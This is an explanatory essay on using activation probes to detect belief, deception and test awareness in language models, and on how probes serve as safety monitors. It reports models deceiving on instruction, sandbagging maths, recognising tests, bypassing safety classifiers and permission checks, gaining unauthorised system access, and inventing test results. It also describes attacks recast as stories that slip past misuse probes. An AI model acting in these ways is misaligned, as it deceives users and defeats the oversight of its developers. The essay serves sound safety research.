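Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's, but the uncle still buys shares based on his own predictions. Similarly, training rewards a probe for extracting the right answer from the model's activations, whether or not the model draws the same conclusion from them.

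*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy:* What a probe decodes from the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence:* The decoded beliefs fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
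- *Uniformity:* The same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use:* The model relies on the state, in a role that suits a belief, to decide what to write.

Azaria and Mitchell aimed only for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues relied on one kind of coherence. The results with *not* show that neither is enough. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found some weak evidence against uniformity in 2023, when they showed that the direction separating true from false can differ even between statements about cities and their negations. One of their explanations was that models represent the truth of each type of statement linearly but have no single feature for truth.

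Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might keep track of truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. But a probe trained on cities would then not show what the model believes about a job applicant, and researchers need probes most for questions whose answers they don't already know.

A probe can't establish by itself that a model uses the state it finds. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. A researcher finds the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and moves it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the state guides its advice. Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler edit, changing the supposed truth direction while the model judged whether a statement was true. A belief should also affect the model's output when nobody has asked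 about truth, as in the umbrella example.

It is also hard to know what effect to expect. When a researcher changes a subject from plural to singular, the model should prefer *is* to *are*. But honest and deceptive models both need to represent the truth, and they use it differently. The researcher therefore has to know something about the model's goals before she can tell whether it uses a state as a belief.

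Some critics think that looking for beliefs in a language model is misguided because the model only predicts words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because that helped them do so. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the criticism, along with the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything that models do. These replies are convincing, but they only show that a model could have beliefs. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular state is a belief.

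### Splitting a truth probe into features

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues built a truth probe that accounts for negation. They fit the activations using both the truth of a statement and whether it is negated, then kept the direction associated with truth. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information this probe reads.

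The team gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and three other subjects, along with negated versions. They instructed Gemma to be deceptive and recorded whether it answered *True* or *False*. A probe on the layer 20 activation at the prompt's last token separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. When the team removed the probe's entire direction by projection, Gemma changed its answer on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when they removed 16 random features. The direction therefore affects Gemma's answers, although most stayed the same without it.

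To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Because it rebuilds the activation from directions $d_i$ with strengths $f_i$, it also splits the probe's score into one part per feature:

$$w\cdot h \;\approx\; \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a tiny change in $f_i$ would affect Gemma's preference for *True* over *False*. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This is well above the 0.02 and 2.4 or so expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those Gemma's answer was most sensitive to.

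The team then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting their contributions $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Gemma still answered *True* or *False* every time. The averages over five runs were:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributors to the probe's score, allowing for activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
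| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers changed, because removing the features closest to the probe's direction took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%).

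The first row makes the result less damaging to probes than the paper's title suggests. The team chose those features by training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score, which accounts for how active each feature is. Removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe led to features that Gemma uses, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them, because a feature can line up with the probe and rarely be active.

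Another problem is that a probe's weights may not be unique. The team also trained logistic regression probes, varying how strongly training penalised large weights. The probes had training accuracies of 98% or more at every setting tried, but their 30 most important features could be almost completely different from one setting to another. The features such a probe appears to rely on may therefore depend on an arbitrary setting.

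The features high in both rankings may not stand for truth either. In a run with 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 of Gemma's answers from *True* to *False* and only 4 from *False* to *True*. The imbalance is partly because Gemma had originally answered *True* to 710 of the statements, but 12% of those answers changed, compared with 4% of the original *False* answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so removing the features didn't make it more honest.

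Tiwari and colleagues explain the drift towards *False* by saying that the features carry evidence of truth. But if Gemma deceived by working out whether a statement was true and reversing the answer, removing that evidence should have pushed it towards *True*. The result also fits features that only make the word *True* more likely. Researchers could check this by asking "Is this statement false?", to which the honest answer is *no* when the statement is true. If the features represent truth, removing them should still affect the answer, even though it no longer contains the word *true*.

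The experiment covers one model and one layer, and the method doesn't always work. The team also tried it on a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B has written code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's score, and removing features barely changed the probe's classifications of the real activations. Most of the signal the probe detected lay outside the features, so removing them could not show whether the model used that signal.

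### Deception on instruction

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to Cooney and colleagues, the training data consists of factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each statement stops a few words early, and the probe learns from the tokens just before that point. This presumably makes it harder for the probe to rely on whether the finished statement is true.

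*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers then tested the probe on quite different material, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The best version, which used logistic regression, separated deceptive replies from honest replies about as well as it separated deceptive replies from unrelated text, so it was probably not just detecting unusual subjects.

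The headline result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold should be the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed, but the code used the score that 1% of the individual tokens in those replies exceed. With the correct threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the correct threshold is higher, so the original one must have falsely flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

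A detection rate of 73% in new situations is still good evidence that Llama's activations differ when it has been set up to deceive, but not that Llama contains a single state for deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, with over 90% accuracy in the best cases. They removed one direction after another and found between 20 and nearly 100 that carried information about whether an argument was deceptive. The models may represent deception many times over, or deceptive arguments may differ from honest ones in many ways that a probe can use.

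### Whose deception is it?

In these experiments, the model deceives because a prompt sets it up to. Safety researchers worry about a model that deceives its developers for its own purposes. Smith and colleagues argue that clear examples of this are scarce, and that without them nobody can test whether a detector would catch it. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, had also worked on Apollo's probe.

Animals deceive in different ways. A stick insect misleads predators just by looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would play differently if she expected something else. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, since it may have no goal of making Alice believe anything. To show that a model is bluffing, researchers have to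 change the model's representation of what its audience knows and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

Role-play makes the labels uncertain too. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, though Gemini may have been writing fiction for a user who wanted fiction. The insider trading scenario, one of the tests for Apollo's probe, also has the model play a character, a trading bot called Alpha.

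In other cases the model may be following instructions. One prompt asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to deceive the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have been sincere, since it didn't hold on to the identity in the same way when they asked it only to pretend. This undermines a common method of labelling lies, which assumes that a model still believes during the test what it said in a neutral setting.

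The obvious remedies solve only part of the problem. Researchers could ignore a model's motives and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also label a reply as deceptive when the reasoning written out before it includes a plan to deceive. This works for many current models, but a detector that does well on replies labelled this way may respond only to deception that the model has put into words.

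Researchers could also study agents that act in the world, whose actions may contradict their statements. Smith and colleagues find this promising but warn that such cases have even more possible explanations.

There might also be no state common to all of a model's deceptions. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having a feature for that kind of attack, because each move comes from a separate search through the possibilities. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like this, but a model's deceptions could likewise come from many different calculations, and a probe that detects some of them might miss the rest.

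### Lies that models learned in training

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples by training versions of two Qwen models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One version treats every user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form, *je suis allée*, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. Another version deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English.

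The translation is better evidence of belief than a denial alone, because the model applies the supposed belief to a task that never mentions it. The team checked this with new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, and the two Qwen models acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of cases. An earlier model by other researchers was supposed to treat users as women, but its replies assumed a man 23% of the time.

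Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was their version of Apollo's probe. The second was a probe they trained to read the model's activation as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third used the model's probabilities for *yes* and *no* on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth was a separate language model that read the transcript, including the reasoning.

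For comparison, they also prompted ordinary models to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians for the three detectors that don't read the text were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
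|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest replies (AUC 0.75), but its threshold, set using ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two. The probe therefore lost accuracy partly because its scores carried less information about lying and partly because the threshold didn't suit the new setting.

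When the team prompted an ordinary Qwen model to deny knowing the user's gender, Apollo's probe did no better than chance, so special training doesn't fully explain the probe's failure on this kind of lie. The probe with the follow-up question did well on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its weaker results on the trained models are therefore more likely due to the training.

The language model that judged the transcripts scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the team had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this favours the judge and that the difficulty is general. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher first has to detect its belief in some other way, so any test contains only lies that somebody could already catch.

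The labels can also be wrong. One public collection labels a reply a lie if the model answers a question incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose but correctly otherwise. An automated check disagreed with the answer listed as correct for 34% of the Llama replies marked as lies, against 13% of those marked honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

Asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model behind Apollo's original probe, is little help in labelling what it believes about itself, because its answers badly fail Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of the model, it confirmed that it had a hidden objective but denied that it had a secret one.

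All four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies as models' general ability increased, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that information about honesty becomes more accessible in more capable models. They haven't tested whether the trend holds for lies that models learn in training.

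### Does the model think the situation is real?

If a model detects that the breach, the president and the secret documents are part of a test, its answers may not be attempts to deceive. Smith and colleagues therefore asked several Google models whether MASK prompts looked like ones they would receive in real use, and included prompts that developers had written for real products as a comparison. All the models except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than the developers' prompts.

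The question may have suggested the idea to the models. The team therefore also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading question, about the most probable job of the person who would write such a prompt. Gemini very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. It can evidently distinguish the two kinds of prompt when asked, but may not do so otherwise.

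A probe could in principle show whether the model has recognised a test without anyone asking the model. But the labels are a problem again, because a probe trained on MASK prompts and real ones could separate them by detecting fiction. It would probably do so easily, since the MASK prompts are full of secret agents and the real ones come from business software. To tell whether the probe detects testing or fiction, researchers would need realistic tests and strange but genuine requests.

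Even these labels would describe the prompt rather than the model. To get closer to what the model has recognised, researchers could run the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. But the probe might learn to detect when the model is about to mention its suspicion, and miss suspicion that the model doesn't mention. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem about labelling deception from written reasoning.

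Steering can test whether the probe's direction affects behaviour. Suppose a model leaks a confidential document in 2 of 100 test runs, and in 10 of 100 after researchers push its activations along that direction, away from "this is a test". This would show that the direction has some influence on leaking. But the model may leak more because it no longer suspects a test, or because the push weakened its caution in general.

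These explanations predict different results in situations that the model already takes to be real. The push should change little there if the direction represents suspicion of a test, but should still make the model more careless if it represents caution. An equally large push in a random direction would show how many of the extra leaks come simply from disturbing the model.

If the result supported the first explanation, it would show that suspicion had reduced the number of leaks in this test. The rate of leaks in real use could still differ from 10%, because the steered model is responding to an invented prompt and real users may rarely create an opportunity like it. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to study the situations that arise in real use.

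Test awareness could also distort tests of deception probes. Cooney and colleagues cite reports of models that behave strategically during evaluations, including one by Thomas Read and Joseph Bloom (2026) about an open model. A capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors and tell easily caught lies during it but subtler lies in real use, which would make the detector's measured accuracy too high. Cooney and colleagues knew of no study that had looked for this directly.

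## What different safety claims need from a probe

Suppose a coding assistant tells a user that its tests passed when it never ran any, and a deception probe gives the reply a high score. A developer could use probe scores like this one to support at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Replies with high scores are often deceptive." | A correlation that holds in deployment |
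| Explanation | "The model wrote this because it represented the claim as a lie." | Interventions on the state that the probe reads |
| Absence | "The score is low, so the model isn't deceiving anyone." | Evidence that every route to deception passes through that state |
| Repair | "Editing this direction stops the false reports." | An effect that is causal and specific |

### Probes as cheap monitors

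A claim that a probe can detect bad outputs doesn't need evidence that the network uses the state the probe reads. The probe can detect those outputs by reading a state that has no effect on them, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

The best evidence that probes work as detectors comes from monitoring for misuse. Labels are more reliable for misuse than for deception, because an expert can usually tell from the conversation whether someone is asking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

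Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every conversation while Claude is still writing. The score is a running average over tokens, so a single odd token rarely sets it off. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

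$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The team ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It cost about a fortieth as much as an earlier design that had a language model check everything. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons past it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but they never got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

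A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also added information to that from a language model classifier. Its scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

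Google has also deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of prompts, produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers a broader category, conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Its probes were trained on synthetic conversations but reached an average AUC above 0.91 on real ones, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors.

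### When conditions change

Developers often know that a probe's score correlates with bad outputs but don't know why, so they may not foresee when the correlation will fail. Someone who knows only that low barometer readings come before storms has the same problem. If they carry a barometer up a mountain, the reading will fall and they will wrongly expect a storm, whereas someone who knows that it measures air pressure will expect the reading to fall.

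Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones that contained whole codebases.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
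| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores explains most of the linear probe's collapse on long prompts. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 5 on average and those of ordinary code score −1. A 1,000-token request scores 5 alone, but with 99,000 tokens of code around it, the average is (5,000 − 99,000)/100,000 = −0.94, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Taking the highest running average avoids this, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless passage will score high by accident.

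On long prompts, the linear probe missed nearly every attack but raised few false alarms, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen nothing wrong. Kramár and colleagues discovered the failure because they had labelled examples of long attacks. They could then fix it because the averaging was part of their own design.

Developers will find it harder to anticipate a probe's failures when it relies on a correlate of harm they don't know about. The number of transformations in a sentence predicted its difficulty only while extra transformations also removed clues to its structure, and nobody knew that until Fodor and Garrett separated the two. A misuse probe might rely on the way people usually phrase attacks. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini rewrite attacks as parts of stories, the probe in the last row of the table missed 42.5% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed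 20.7%, so the rewriting made attacks harder to detect in general, but it affected the probe more. If developers train a model to keep a probe's score low, the model may learn to lower the score without behaving any better.

Detection doesn't require evidence that the model uses the state a probe reads, but such evidence would still be useful. If the model needs that state to help with an attack, someone who disguises a request well enough to suppress it should also get less help, whereas an attacker can suppress a mere by-product without losing any help.

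### One bad case in 10,000

Even a probe that works equally well in every condition will mostly raise false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of bad replies and falsely flags 1% of good ones, and that one reply in 10,000 is bad. In a million replies, 100 are bad, and the probe flags 95 of these. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good ones, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

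$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

For detection, the probe is useful as a first stage because it reduces a million replies to about 10,000 while keeping nearly all the bad ones. If a second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 90 of the 95 bad replies and 100 of the 9,999 good ones, so almost half of the remaining flags are right. If both monitors wrongly flag the same good replies, the second adds very little. The low agreement that Cunningham and colleagues found between their probe and their classifier is therefore valuable. Even so, their system flags five in 10,000 conversations, so if one in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of its flags could be right.

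A flag alone isn't enough to start an explanation, because more than 99% of flagged replies are not bad. The developer whose assistant invented test results has better evidence than a flag that the report is false, such as a log with no tests in it, but she still needs to find out why the assistant wrote the report.

Absence claims seem to do much better if the probe catches 95% of the kind of bad reply that matters. Only 5 of the 989,906 replies without a flag are then bad, or about one in 198,000. If the probe catches only 5% of a new kind, the figure is about one in 10,400, close to the developer's starting rate of one in 10,000. In both cases most of the reassurance comes from the low base rate, which she has to get from another source.

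For repair, the danger is side effects. If the developer applies an edit to every reply and it spoils one good reply in a thousand, it will spoil about 1,000 replies to fix at most 100. Editing only the flagged replies would reduce this damage but leave the 5 missed replies unchanged.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe that scored well overall but failed as an alarm. An agent, a model that acts by using software tools, read text containing a planted instruction to do something harmful. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Its AUC was 0.92, but when Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts.

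This is possible because the AUC compares all pairs of good and bad cases, while the threshold depends on the highest-scoring good cases. Suppose 8 of 100 good cases score higher than every bad case, and the other 92 score lower than every bad case. The AUC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5 of the good cases misses all the bad ones.

Gao's test had two fewer bad cases than planned, and Gao treats it as too small to be conclusive. In two other settings, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, monitors that combined activations with other observable information caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms. These detectors are useful, but the AUC alone does not determine those percentages.

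False alarms also accumulate when a task gives the probe several chances to raise one. If it falsely flags 5% of harmless attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A low false alarm rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a developer must test the probe on at least 59 independent harmless cases and get no flags, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. In the example with a million replies, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half of the flags to be right. Confirming that rate the same way would take about 30,000 harmless cases with no flags.

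### Explanation, absence and repair

To explain why the assistant falsely reported that the tests passed, the developer could change the state that supposedly represents the claim as a lie and rerun the rest of the computation. If the assistant still writes that the tests passed, the state accompanied the false report but probably didn't cause it. The assistant may have written the sentence because reports of finished work in its training data usually end that way. If the report changes, the developer still has to check whether her edit worked through a route the model doesn't normally use, and whether the state represents lying or something that goes with it, such as missing evidence.

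Gao argues that a probe can outperform a monitor that reads only the text without having found a hidden intention, because activations computed from a text add no information to it. They may only make the information already there easier to extract.

An absence claim is harder to support because a model may have many routes to the same behaviour. BERT held spare copies of a subject's grammatical number, and deceptive arguments differed from honest ones along dozens of directions. A developer could test for other routes by removing the state that the probe reads and then instructing the model to deceive. If the model still deceives successfully, at least one route avoids that state, and a low probe score is weak evidence of honesty. If it fails but still does other tasks normally, the absence claim becomes more plausible, but only for the kinds of deception the developer tested.

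Claims that something is absent also depend on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later found the fourth among transcripts its search had missed.

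Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. These scans read text rather than activations, but a probe also can't detect anything in a conversation where nobody runs it.

To support a repair claim, an edit has to correct the bad behaviour and leave other behaviour unchanged. An edit that stops the assistant from inventing test results is a poor repair if it also stops it from reporting real ones. The developer should try the edit on sessions where the assistant ran tests and sessions where it didn't. She should also check that the edit removed the false reports rather than replacing them with other false ones.

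Repairing a behaviour doesn't require a correct explanation of it, as long as the edit works reliably. But an edit that nobody understands may stop working when conditions change, as may a detector that relies on an unknown correlate.

### What a model could do and what it tends to do

A model that writes good detective stories has to keep track of who is lying to whom, so a probe might find a representation of deception in a model that never deceives its users. The representation is evidence about the model's capability (what it could do), but provides very little evidence about its propensity (how often it does something when it has the opportunity).

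Decodability is weak evidence even of capability, since networks can carry information they don't use. It shows at most that the information is available to the model. To deceive successfully, the model would also have to keep its story consistent and predict what its audience will believe.

The distinction between capability and propensity resembles Chomsky's between competence and performance. Speakers who misunderstand a sentence with deeply embedded clauses fall short of their competence because their memory is limited. But when a model could deceive its users and doesn't, that isn't a shortfall caused by a limitation, so developers can't infer its propensity from its capability and a list of its limitations.

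Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. To measure capability, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. It succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, and in 16–17% when the monitor could. Because Anthropic told it to do the harmful task, these figures don't measure how often Mythos 5.1 secretly does harmful things in real tasks.

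To assess propensity, Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company. It found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task. This low rate doesn't show that the model is unable to do so more often or that it has no concept of a permission check. The rate also excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

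A model may behave well in a test because it lacks the relevant concept, because it has the concept but is disinclined to act on it, or because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the last possibility for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator use activation-reading tools to examine transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the activation readings connect this awareness to a specific choice. In Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% in Mythos 5.1.

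cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because the 43% could include models behaving better to pass a test and models behaving worse because they think nothing is real. The scoring scale also makes a claim about explanation, since it connects a state to a choice. Readings and a judge's opinion can suggest such a connection, but an intervention that suppresses the awareness is needed to test it and to measure the effect.

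### Two published safety arguments

The system card for Mythos 5.1 also uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description, to check whether the model is hiding its intentions. A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differed from or went beyond what the model wrote, and people reviewed the results.

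In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it could not run code. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic calls this "fabrication awareness".

The transcript confirms that the reading correctly detected an invented result. The word "awareness" suggests something closer to an explanation, that the model knew the result was invented and wrote it anyway. That may be true, but the activation may have represented only that the session had no tools for running code, and the autoencoder may have added the rest when it put this into words. Anthropic reports no intervention in this analysis. It could compare the descriptions with those from a session in which the model did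 run the game, then change the relevant state and see whether the model still claims a result.

Anthropic concludes that none of its findings are "indicators of significant misalignment concerns". This cautious claim of absence has some support, because the investigator looked mainly at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as worrying, and the readings could have revealed something much worse behind those cases, if it existed. But the sample leaves out bad behaviour that the monitoring missed, and all the activations came from an early version of the model, which further training may have changed. Anthropic's assessment also draws on about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour.

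Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more ambitious absence claim. It argues that the models it covers, including Mythos 5, are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and is unknown to Anthropic. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the covered models were trained, and the alignment assessment.

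Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that when the model does something reckless for a user, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive." Strictly, this means only that a representation of transgression was present during the action. The claim that the model acted recklessly despite that awareness, or because of it, would be an explanation of the action and would need evidence from an intervention.

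Using several arguments is sensible because no single reading then has to cover every route to misalignment. But the arguments can share a weakness. If models recognise tests, this could distort both the behavioural assessment of the current version and the experience with earlier ones. The *Risk Report* lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

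Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described. They could not check the readings, or whether another probe or an intervention on the same activations would have given a different result.
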